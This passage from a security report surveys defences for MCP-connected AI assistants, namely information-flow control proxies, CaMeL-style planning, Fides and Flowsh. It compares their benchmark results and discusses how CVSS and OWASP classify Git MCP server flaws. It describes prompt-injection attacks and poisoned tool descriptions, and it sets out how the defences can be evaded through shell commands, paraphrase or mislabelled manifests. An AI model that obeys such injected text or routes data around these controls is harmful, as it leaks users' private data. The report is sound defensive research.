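McLean also explains why testing one run at a time cannot establish secrecy of this kind. If a system can produce any public output after any secret input, its outputs reveal nothing about the secret. If a developer then removes every run except those in which the system copies the secret input to its public output, the outputs reveal the whole secret, even though each remaining run was also possible in the secure system. Removing some of a secure design's possible behaviour can therefore make it insecure.

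An AI assistant that uses tools has feedback, because the model reads each result before it writes the next call. A fixed program that runs each tool once and only passes data forward has no feedback, so the more favourable results may apply to it. The model is also far from restrictive, because after it has read a private repository, anything in its context may affect what it writes in a public one. McCullough's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such a session, even if every connected server is restrictive.

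## Restricting what combinations of tools can do

A program outside a language model can limit what the model's tool calls do, even though nobody can make the model itself restrictive in McCullough's sense. The program sits between the model and its tools, compares each call with the earlier ones and refuses any that would break a rule. A forbidden call fails even if the model follows an attacker's note. Safety then depends on whether the rule is right and whether every relevant action passes through the program.

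Suppose the web shop's developer connects an assistant to two servers, one that reads the shop's order database and one that updates the project's public issue tracker on GitHub. A customer has reported on the tracker that order 4711 failed, and the developer asks the assistant to find the cause and update the issue. The update must not include the customer's name or address. An attacker may have added a comment asking for the full record "for debugging", but the model could also paste in too much of the record without any attack. Permissions for single calls don't prevent this, because the task needs both the database and the tracker.

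### Permissions that can only shrink

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe a system that attaches a *budget* to every piece of data, which lists the places the data may go. An entry can be narrow, such as sending to addresses with a certain prefix or writing to one directory. When a tool combines several inputs, the system computes the output's budget like this:

```
budget(output) = limit(tool) ∩ budget(input 1) ∩ ... ∩ budget(input n)
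```

The symbol ∩ keeps only the entries that appear in every list, so data can lose permissions as it moves from tool to tool but can never regain them.

In the example, the order record's budget might allow it to be shown only to the developer, while the issue's text might also be allowed on the public tracker. A summary of both may go only to the developer, so ChainCaps refuses a call that would post it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, unless somebody has authorised an exception, an allowed call sends data only where the budgets of all the data's original sources permit.

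A model can also rewrite what it has read, and no program can determine which words in the context led to a particular sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context, shrinks it whenever new data enters, and applies it to everything the model writes. Once the model has read the order record, it cannot post even "We are looking into this". A signed, single-use token can authorise such a request.

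Whoever deploys the tools must write a *manifest* for each one. It states the starting budget of the data the tool supplies, the places the tool can send data, and the limit on its outputs. ChainCaps is an MCP proxy of about 1,200 lines of code that needs no changes to the model or the servers. It adds a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call.

Jiang and colleagues tested it with 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, running each three times on five models.

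| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Successful attacks fell sharply for every model. The researchers also tested harder legitimate scenarios, which the last column does not include, and ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of them. Resetting the context's budget at the start of each task reduced this to 20%.

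### Rules about the order of calls

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, use a case much like the web shop's, in which an assistant reads database records and then updates a GitHub project. ToolGuardian first decides whether to admit each tool at all, then checks the calls made during a task. Both tools pass the first stage, since neither can read sensitive data and also send it out. Both calls also fit what the task allows. A rule about the sequence then blocks the workflow:

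```
block the workflow if
    call 1 reads sensitive data, and
    call 2 updates an outside project, and
    call 1 comes before call 2, and
    no exception permits this transfer
```

This rule considers only the types of calls and their sequence. Like ChainCaps, it would therefore block a harmless update once the assistant had read the order. Ravindran and Deochake wrote their rules in Answer Set Programming, a logic language in which a solver works out every conclusion that follows from the rules and facts. The same facts always give the same decision, and a reviewer can see which rule caused it.

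ToolGuardian collects facts about the tool from its description, a record of the program's requests to the operating system, trial runs with imitation services and, if available, the source code. It does not rely on the server's author to label the tool. People still have to write the rules and specify what each task may do.

The researchers tested the admission stage on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones based on real MCP servers. Without source code, ToolGuardian rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, but it restricted all eight harmless tools. With source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, and restricted the other six harmless tools. Seeing the source code made useful tools seem more dangerous because many of them can run programs or contact outside services.

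ToolGuardian decided all 20 test scenarios for the second stage correctly. This is weak evidence, as Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge, because they designed the scenarios and the rules together. Judging from their published scores, 14 of the scenarios should have been blocked and only six allowed, so the test was a poor measure of how many legitimate tasks the rules would stop. A version of the policy written as ordinary program code gave a more useful result. It also scored 20 out of 20, but after the researchers removed its rules about sequences, it allowed four of the 14 dangerous workflows. The solver took very little time, and most of the effort went into writing and checking the rules.

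Doshi and colleagues propose a way to find the rules in the first place. They adapt a method from aviation safety that starts with the people a system could harm. The shop's customers value their privacy, so one possible loss is the publication of an address, and the dangerous behaviour is copying order details into a public issue. The developer turns this into a rule about data and tools, which a program independent of the model then enforces in one of four ways:

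- A *blocklist* forbids a flow, such as private order data going to the public tracker.
- A *mustlist* requires one, such as a message to the customer after the assistant closes the issue.
- An *allowlist* lets a safe flow proceed without asking anybody.
- *Confirmation* leaves uncertain cases to the user.

Under this proposal, MCP servers would have to label what their tools can do, whether their data is confidential and whether their output is trustworthy. The database server would mark the order "private" and the tracker's server would mark its update tool as writing to an external service, so the host could block the combination without interpreting the text. Doshi and colleagues have tested the idea only in the small Alloy model of a calendar assistant, which doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed, how many tasks would be lost or what the running costs would be in a working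 system.

The Model Context Protocol's existing annotations are optional. In March 2026 the project listed proposals for more annotations, covering trust and secrets. It reported that GitHub and OpenAI were writing the trust and sensitivity proposals together because of gaps they had found in production. Names such as `secretHint` suggest that the new annotations would also be hints, whereas Doshi and colleagues want required labels.

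### Planning before reading

The harmless update fails under ChainCaps because the model has already read the order. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by never showing the order to the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A *privileged model* sees the user's request and writes a short program. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads outside data and returns values to that program. For the web shop, the program might be:

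```python
order = read_order(4711)
cause = ask_quarantined_model("Why did this order fail?", order)
update_issue(12, cause)
```

An *interpreter*, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, makes the tool calls. If the program also reads the issue's comments, the attacker's note reaches only the quarantined model, which can return a misleading value but cannot add a tool call to the program.

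This separation alone would not protect the customer, because the program legitimately contains a call that publishes text. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. The value `cause` comes from the order, so only the shop's staff may read it, and a policy function refuses to send it to a public tracker. The program could still post "We are looking into this", because that sentence comes from the privileged model, which never saw the order. Developers write the policies in Python, and somebody has to specify who may read each data source.

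*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's Fides, which plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Its *information-flow labels* record who may read the data (confidentiality) and whether the data is trusted (integrity). If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a text based on both. A text based on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Fides replaces restricted data with a variable name, so the planning model can pass the data to a tool without reading it.

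Fides can also limit how much a hidden value reveals. The developer might have the quarantined model choose the cause from "payment declined", "invalid address" and "out of stock". Such an answer cannot contain a street address, so a policy could allow the assistant to publish it. The developer would still have to decide that this information about a customer's order may become public.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the number of successful attacks, excluding cases the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

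| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack in both systems, but hiding data let the model complete far more of the office, banking and Slack tasks. Fides lost some tasks because the model had trouble using the hidden variables, and a better model can reduce that loss. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

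Jiang and colleagues report that ChainCaps blocked 2.5 to 4 times as many recorded attacks as their imitation of Fides. The imitation gave each piece of data a single sensitivity level, whereas Fides can store a list of readers, so the result is weak evidence of which system is better.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) offer a fairer comparison in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They reran CaMeL alongside their own agent, Randori, on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, running each task three times. Randori is written in a programming language they designed, which tracks labels on every value. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column vary.

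| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

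CaMeL's policies reduced the number of tasks it completed by nearly half and prevented only a handful of attacks, because separating the two models had already stopped most attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the planned program would never contain. The web shop's task belongs with the other 47, where the plan includes a call the attacker can use and only a policy can protect the data.

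Randori kept more tasks working because its generated program can *endorse* chosen data, meaning it treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The program does this before it sees any outside text, so an attacker cannot request an endorsement. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an endorsement in a task that told the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Randori also implements only some of CaMeL's policies. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are wide, at about 19 percentage points for Randori with GPT-5.2 and 27 for CaMeL with policies.

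CaMeLoT, one of CaMeL's successors, checks the whole program against rules about time and order before any tool runs. It could reject the web shop's program before the assistant opens the database, and show the privileged model which path through the program broke the rule so that the model can write a new program. Nikolaou and colleagues simplify loops to make this check possible, which means it can reject safe programs. Conditions that depend on actual values, such as a list of readers, still can't be checked until the program runs.

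*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click and type on a screen. The plan has to cover what may appear there, so an average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker still could not add steps, but a fake cookie notice could send the agent down a branch that the plan already contained. The researchers left out data policies because a click has no fixed meaning and might close a window or publish an order.

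*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. The researchers also tested this design without policies, because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. Neither study therefore shows how well its design would keep an order record out of a public issue when the plan includes both reading the record and writing to the issue.

### Wrong labels

If somebody marks the order database as public, ChainCaps and CaMeL will both let the assistant publish the customer's address. Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with manifests of varying quality. With manifests written by experts, it blocked every attack and completed every legitimate task. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks and still completed every legitimate task. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and completed only half the legitimate tasks. Poor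 labels can therefore cause a system to block harmless calls while also missing dangerous ones.

The tests of Fides avoided much of this difficulty because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is a reasonable way to test the enforcement, but a company has no list of future attacks to base its labels on.

A server's author may also mislabel a tool on purpose. Doshi and colleagues consider labels from a company's own servers trustworthy, and suggest approved vendors or certification for other servers. As with AttestMCP, a certified server can still misbehave. ToolGuardian's trial runs can expose a false description, but only if they trigger the hidden behaviour.

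If a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps blocks it when words in its name and description suggest that it can send data out. This filter caught every tool in the researchers' collection that could send data out, but it also flagged many harmless ones. If an honest author leaves out the manifest, the result will therefore probably be inconvenience rather than a leak, but a malicious author can choose words that avoid the filter.

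### Calls that bypass the proxy

A proxy can apply its rules only to data that passes through it. If the assistant can run shell commands, one command could fetch the order from the database and post it to GitHub. ChainCaps would receive a single call to a command tool and never receive the order itself. Most of the attacks that still worked in its tests either hid data this way, inside a shell command or a script that the assistant saved and ran later, or used indirect prompt injection. An editor's built-in functions cause the same problem if they don't go through the proxy.

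*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) moves the checks into the shell. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files the command opens, and sends all the command's network traffic through a separate program. The command takes on the labels of everything it opens. If a command opens a file of orders that only staff may read and then tries to contact GitHub, Flowsh blocks the request and reports the destination so that the assistant can ask the user for permission. Flowsh also holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the checks. Labels stay with the files, so a later session cannot remove a restriction just by reading an old file.

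Flowsh cannot track what a program does with the data. It treats a file as fully read as soon as a command opens it, even if the program uses nothing from it. It also treats all of `github.com` as one destination, so the developer could not allow updates to a private tracker there while forbidding them on the public one.

### What a paraphrase or a decision reveals

A filter that searches outgoing text for the customer's exact address would miss "the yellow house opposite the station". ChainCaps handles paraphrases like this by restricting everything the model writes after reading the record. When Jiang and colleagues removed this part of the system, the share of recorded attacks that ChainCaps blocked fell by seven percentage points. In Fides and CaMeL, the quarantined model's answer keeps the restrictions of the data it came from, even if the wording changes.

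A decision can also reveal a secret without copying any text. Suppose the assistant adds the tag "billing" to the public issue only if the customer has unpaid bills. The word "billing" was already in the program, but anyone who sees the tag can infer that the customer owes money. Fides doesn't prevent such leaks. Costa and colleagues judged that full protection would be too restrictive, because it would essentially rule out public actions after the agent had used any private data.

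CaMeL tracks many such decisions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Suppose a program sets `overdue` to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the customer has paid. CaMeL restricts the variable when the program makes that change. If the customer has not paid, the program skips the change, so the "yes" stays unrestricted and can go into a public issue. An attacker cannot write the program, so this leak would normally require the privileged model to write such code itself.

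Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the loop that restarts CaMeL after an error. Whether a policy stopped the program can depend on a secret, and CaMeL does not track the loop, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. Their own language moves the loop inside the tracked program, and they used a proof checker to verify that programs in it do not leak in either of these ways. The proof still assumes that data is labelled correctly, and endorsement deliberately weakens the guarantee for the endorsed data.

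### Rules too strict to keep

Restrictions accumulate during a long task, a problem that researchers call *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that passed results to one another and remembered every restriction. They mainly measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced this share in every arrangement they tried, as did using more agents. But the label spread even when agents exchanged only what the task required. The simulation used no language models and did not measure how many tasks would fail.

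A system can ask the user for approval whenever a rule blocks a call, but Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. A developer who has to approve every harmless issue update may also approve the one containing the address, or turn the rule off.

Flowsh aims to request users' approval less often. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, it made 22.5 times fewer requests and completed 9.7 points fewer tasks. In a separate test where nobody could approve actions, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the researchers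 let the attacker control everything the model wrote after the injection. Users may read each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, but these results do not measure that.

### Giving a session fewer tools

The developer could also avoid the problem by using two sessions, which requires no manifest or proxy. The first session has access to the order database but not to the issue tracker or any other way to send data out. In that session, the assistant reports that the address form rejects postcodes with a space. The developer then opens a second session, which has access to the tracker but not the database, and asks the assistant to post that one sentence. The assistant in the second session cannot publish the customer's address because it never receives it.

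Moving the sentence between sessions requires the same decision as an exception in ChainCaps or an endorsement in Randori, but the person moving it sees exactly what will become public. The separation fails if the sessions share a folder, a stored memory or a shell that can reach the database. Working this way also takes time, so it suits an occasional bug report better than a support desk that handles hundreds of orders a day.

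Letting the model choose its tools is easier but gives weaker protection. Costa and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, in which the model removes the tools it does not need before it starts the task. This cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. In the web shop, however, the model would keep both the database and the tracker, because the developer's request needs both.

For a person with a few servers, separate sessions are the better first step, because the model can't call a tool that isn't in its session, even if every label is wrong. A company that runs the same workflow all day has more reason to write and test labels for it. It should still remove tools the workflow doesn't need, especially a general-purpose shell, which could be used to send data around a proxy.

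## How the flaws are identified, classified and scored

To find known flaws in its tool servers, a company usually checks public vulnerability records. Each record lists the flaw's identifying number, the type of mistake behind it and a severity score. Several organisations contribute to these records, and their scores for one flaw in the Git server differ by as much as 2.7 points out of ten.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

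A *CVE* number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises software companies, open-source projects, researchers and others to assign the numbers. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) state that the organisation whose remit fits best, often the product's supplier, should have the first opportunity to assign one. If it declines, an assigner of last resort can assign the number, according to the program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024). GitHub assigned the numbers for the three flaws that Cyata found in the Git server and published the records on 17 December 2025.

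Assigners also decide how many vulnerabilities a report contains, partly by asking whether a developer could fix each one independently. GitHub gave the Git server's three defects separate numbers but used a single number for the argument injection in both `git_diff` and `git_checkout`.

A *CWE* number identifies a type of weakness. The unrestricted `git_init` tool and the missing check on `--repository` are both classified as CWE-22, path traversal. The `git_diff` flaw is CWE-88, argument injection. These labels help developers look for similar mistakes, but they don't determine the repair. The maintainers fixed one CWE-22 flaw by deleting a tool and the other by adding a check.

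A *CVSS* score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical. FIRST, a non-profit for security response teams, owns CVSS. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), suppliers and public databases typically provide only a *base score*, which assumes a reasonable worst case. Users are supposed to adjust it for known attacks and their own set-up.

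CVSS measures how serious an attack could be, not how likely one is. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. On 22 October 2026, the EPSS estimate for the missing path check was 7%, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities, according to the public database GCVE (2025).

### Why the scores differ

The table compares GitHub's scores with those of GitLab and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs. GitHub used CVSS 4.0, released in November 2023, and the other two used the older version 3.1.

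| Flaw | Type | GitHub (4.0) | GitLab (3.1) | NVD (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, `git_init` | CWE-22 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-68144, `git_diff` and `git_checkout` | CWE-88 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| CVE-2025-68145, missing path check | CWE-22 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 9.1 |

The Hacker News swaps the scores of two flaws. It lists CVE-2025-68144 at 8.1 under CVSS version 3.1 and 6.4 under version 4.0, and CVE-2025-68145 at 7.1 and 6.3. The official CVE record for CVE-2025-68144 gives 6.3, and both GitLab and the NVD data published by the security company Intruder give 7.1.

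GitLab and NVD disagree about the missing path check because of a single answer. Version 3.1 adds a number for the damage to a number for how easy the attack is, then rounds up to the next tenth. GitLab recorded that the attack needs a user to take part, and NVD recorded that it does not:

```
GitLab:  5.177 (damage) + 2.835 (ease) = 8.012  ->  8.1
NVD:     5.177 (damage) + 3.887 (ease) = 9.064  ->  9.1
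```

GitLab and GitHub both recorded that the attack needs a user to take part, while NVD recorded that it doesn't. GitLab and GitHub's answer fits the usual attack better, since a developer has to ask the assistant to read something that contains the attacker's text. NVD's answer would suit an assistant that reads incoming messages unattended.

Cyata attributes the larger gap, between 8.8 and 6.5 for `git_init`, to version 4.0's more granular method, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). That explains part of the gap, but the scorers also disagreed about where the damage occurs.

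Version 4.0 rates damage to the *vulnerable system*, which contains the flaw, separately from damage to any *subsequent system* that the attack reaches through it. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68143* (2025) lists GitHub's rating under version 4.0 and NVD's under version 3.1. GitHub recorded no damage to the Git server and high damage to other systems. NVD also recorded high damage, but it rated *Scope* as "unchanged", meaning that the damage stays within the area that the vulnerable program's security rules govern.

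The two versions treat damage outside the vulnerable software in opposite ways. If NVD had agreed with GitHub that the damage falls outside the Git server, its version 3.1 score would have risen from 8.8 to 9.6. GitHub's score would have risen from medium to high if it had recorded the damage against the Git server itself.

CVSS version 4.0 bases its scores on expert judgment rather than a simple formula. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how experts compared groups of answers, which FIRST then ranked and converted into scores. Five members of FIRST's working group each marked where the medium, high and critical ratings should begin, and FIRST averaged their choices.

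The guide's examples partly support both sides. If a flaw in a simple PDF reader exposes the user's other files, the guide counts this as damage to the vulnerable system, because the reader has no access rules of its own. A web application that is supposed to edit only its own pages has such rules, so if a flaw lets an attacker reach other files, the damage is to a subsequent system. The Git server resembles the web application when `--repository` is set, which supports GitHub's answer for the missing path check. It is more like the PDF reader without that option, so GitHub's answer for `git_init` is harder to defend.

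Other projects also have trouble with this boundary. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a post on the forum of the wiki software XWiki, a user of CVSS 4.0 asks how to fill in the new elements. Large differences in score between versions are not unusual either. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a Node.js flaw that scores 7.3 under version 3.1 and 5.4 under version 4.0.

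All three scorers may also have overrated how remote the attack is. They recorded it as coming over a network, but an editor normally starts the Git server on the same machine and communicates with it over STDIO. FIRST's guide to CVSS version 3.1 classifies an attack as "local" when one program receives malicious data over a network and passes it to a second program that has the flaw. A host that reads a web page and then calls the Git server seems to fit that description. Changing the attack vector from network to local would lower the `git_init` score from 8.8 to 7.8.

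### Attacks that need a second component

Cyata's researchers had to use both the Git server and the file server to run their own commands, but CVSS rates one vulnerability at a time. Both versions of CVSS offer only guidance for *vulnerability chaining*, the use of several flaws in one attack. The analyst lists each flaw with its own score and may then calculate a combined score, based on how easy it is to exploit the flaw that lets the attacker in and how much damage the most harmful flaw can do.

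FIRST gives an example of an attacker using two flaws together. The first lets a remote attacker run code with limited impact, if a user takes some action. The second gives someone who can already run code on the machine full control of it. Under CVSS 3.1, the first flaw scores 6.3, the second 7.8, and the two together 8.8.

The method doesn't fit Cyata's attack, because the file server contributed no flaw. It wrote files to a directory the user had let it write to, so there is no second score to combine. NVD's answers for `git_init` happen to match those for FIRST's combined attack, but NVD doesn't mention the file server in its record or explain why it rated the damage so high.

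An analyst should rate only damage they are confident an attacker can cause. In another of FIRST's examples, a remote attacker steals an administrator's password. The analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use it, so the rating covers only the loss of secrecy. By the same reasoning, a base score for `git_init` should account for the files an attacker could read or damage with the Git server's tools, but not for commands that depend on another product.

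A developer who runs both servers can change the answers to reflect the combination in their own set-up, and FIRST permits this even when it raises the score. But the developer has to know that the combination is dangerous, and the official description of CVE-2025-68143 mentions neither the file server nor Git filters. In guidance for AI researchers, the CVE Program recommends that records include relevant configurations and deployment dependencies when available.

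### Lists of risks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has two lists that cover tool servers. The OWASP MCP Top 10 is still in beta. The other list covers *agentic applications*, in which a model plans and carries out tasks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released it in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

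The MCP list mixes several kinds of category. "Command Injection & Execution" is mainly a coding error, "Software Supply Chain Attacks" is a route into the system, and "Lack of Audit and Telemetry" is a missing precaution. The agentic list more often describes what goes wrong with the agent. Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) lists the ten categories, including "Agent Goal Hijack", "Cascading Failures" and "Rogue Agents".

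Academic threat models are more systematic. Huang and colleagues, who tested poisoned tools on seven hosts, also listed 57 threats to five parts of an MCP system: the host with its client, the model, the server, external data and the authorization server. They sorted the threats with *STRIDE*, which mostly groups threats by kind of harm. Its categories are spoofing (pretending to be somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

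Two attacks show how differently these schemes work. In Invariant Labs' attack, the description of a number-adding tool told the model to copy the user's login key into an argument. Cyata's attack targeted the Git and file servers. The table shows where each attack fits best, judging from the category descriptions.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Poisoned description | Git and file server chain |
|---|---|---|---|
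| CWE | Error in the software | Possibly CWE-1427, prompt injection | CWE-22 for `git_init`; nothing for the combination |
| OWASP MCP list | A mixture, often the attack route | MCP03, Tool Poisoning | MCP06, Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads, followed by MCP05, Command Injection & Execution |
| OWASP agentic list | What goes wrong with the agent | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, leading to ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, leading to ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution |
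| STRIDE | Kind of harm | Tampering and information disclosure | Tampering and elevation of privilege |

A poisoned tool description is hard to place in CWE because the attacker wrote it on purpose, so any error must be in the host that accepted it. CWE-1427 covers software that fails to neutralise input when it builds a prompt. But according to mapping guidance published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a different weakness type may fit better if the software should not have trusted the source of the text at all.

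The tool chain is also hard to classify, because neither OWASP list has a category for tools that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The closest is ASI02, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. This describes the attack as an observer would see it, but doesn't identify which pair of tools to separate.

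Different sources also use the same term to mean different things. OWASP's "Tool Poisoning" includes compromised tool outputs, whereas Invariant Labs used the term for instructions in a tool's description. An attacker's comment in a GitHub issue could therefore fall under either MCP03 or MCP06. As a result, two companies that count incidents by OWASP category could get different totals from the same reports.

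Huang and colleagues also rated each threat with *DREAD*, which adds scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50. The score reflects the researchers' own judgement and is not comparable with a CVSS score, because it rates a class of attack rather than a flaw in one product. They also give tool poisoning priority because it "ranks #1" in OWASP's list for language-model applications, but the top entry in that list covers every kind of prompt injection.

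### Risks without a number

CVE numbers are for vulnerabilities in products. The CVE Program's definition covers weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. Many risks of connecting tools to a model don't clearly meet this definition.

A supplier that considers starting any configured command to be intended behaviour of the STDIO design is unlikely to assign it a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's rules, other assigners should accept a supplier's decision that a vulnerability exists, but if the supplier refuses to assign a number, the assigner of last resort can disagree.

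Under the rules, assigners should treat a default setting that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but they may make an exception if the setting is well documented and widely known. The Git server still opens any repository it can reach when the user doesn't set `--repository`, and its documentation warns about this, so an assigner could reasonably decide either way on whether this default is a vulnerability.

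A model's susceptibility to adversarial input usually gets no CVE number. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally cover applications and frameworks, not models, because this susceptibility is a statistical property that developers must deal with in the application's design. The CVE Board's AI working group has also emphasised that most problems arise in applications, and has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a number.

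This approach makes sense for repairs, because an application's developer can stop an assistant from sending data to strangers, but nobody can patch a model to refuse every malicious instruction. However, a user who checks only CVE records will not learn that one model follows far more poisoned descriptions than another. A new wording that gets past an injection filter would not normally qualify for a CVE record either, because the rules generally exclude bypasses of defences that are "inherently imperfect".

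The CVE system also mostly excludes deliberately malicious software. Assigners must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, although they may assign a CVE number if someone has altered a legitimate product to make it malicious. OSV's database of malicious packages lists the fake Postmark server, so a company that searches only for CVE numbers could miss it.

*Combinations with no single owner* are the hardest case. The Git server's maintainers could get a CVE number for the `git_init` flaw because the defect was in their product. If an attacker uses the file server to plant a filter in an existing repository, each maintainer can say that their server works as documented. The host's developer is the most likely owner because the host puts both servers in one session, but the user chose to install them.

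### Counting MCP vulnerabilities

In *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, Dumbris writes that "through all of 2024 and 2025, the Model Context Protocol had zero assigned CVEs," then lists nine for the first quarter of 2026. If the first figure covers the same kinds of products as the second, it is wrong. At least seven flaws in MCP software had CVE numbers before 2026: three in the Git server, two in the file server, one in MCP Inspector and one in `mcp-remote`. If the first figure covers only the protocol itself, the two aren't comparable, because the nine flaws in 2026 are in servers and related tools. The figures therefore don't support the claim that the number of vulnerabilities is accelerating from zero.

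Even a careful search can miss records because the names in them vary. The official description of CVE-2025-68143 contains the words "Model Context Protocol", but the descriptions of the Git server's other two flaws contain only `mcp-server-git`. The supplier is "modelcontextprotocol" in the official CVE record for the missing path check and "lfprojects" in NVD's data for `git_init`. Anyone who counts MCP vulnerabilities also has to decide whether to include code editors, sign-in libraries and web applications that happen to start MCP servers.

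A narrow definition of "AI vulnerability" can make the total very small. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted 13 confirmed AI-related CVEs up to that point in the year, three of them involving prompt injection. MCP software alone had at least seven CVEs by the end of 2025, but most of those are ordinary coding errors, which such a count might leave out.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a more explicit method, in which a group of AI agents sorted CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. Every record gets a category, but the categories don't separate MCP from other AI software.

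Shi and colleagues used a collection of 53 publicly reported flaws in MCP servers to test warnings in tool descriptions. The collection covers only taint-style flaws, such as command injection, and leaves out poisoned descriptions, login errors and flaws in hosts. The count is therefore a minimum for one family of server flaws, not a total for MCP.

Other researchers count vulnerable servers instead of published records. According to Huang and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues studied 1,899 open-source servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them (about 137) and tool poisoning in 5.5% (about 104). The 7.2% rate is much higher than the rates below 1% in the source-code studies of taint-style flaws, probably because it covers more kinds of flaw, including missing authentication. Neither percentage can be converted into a number of CVEs, because a flaw can go unreported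 for years and one server can have several flaws.

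## How the flaws are reported and patched

A flaw normally gets a CVE record only after someone reports it and the software's maintainers accept the report. For the Git server, acceptance took 78 days. Another 98 days passed before the maintainers committed the last fixes and GitHub published the records.

### The Git server's 176 days

Cyata's researchers sent Anthropic their first report on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive vulnerability reports. It covered the unchecked `repo_path` and the use of `git_init` to read files from almost any directory. The next day Anthropic marked the report "informative", a HackerOne status for reports that contain useful information but don't require a fix.

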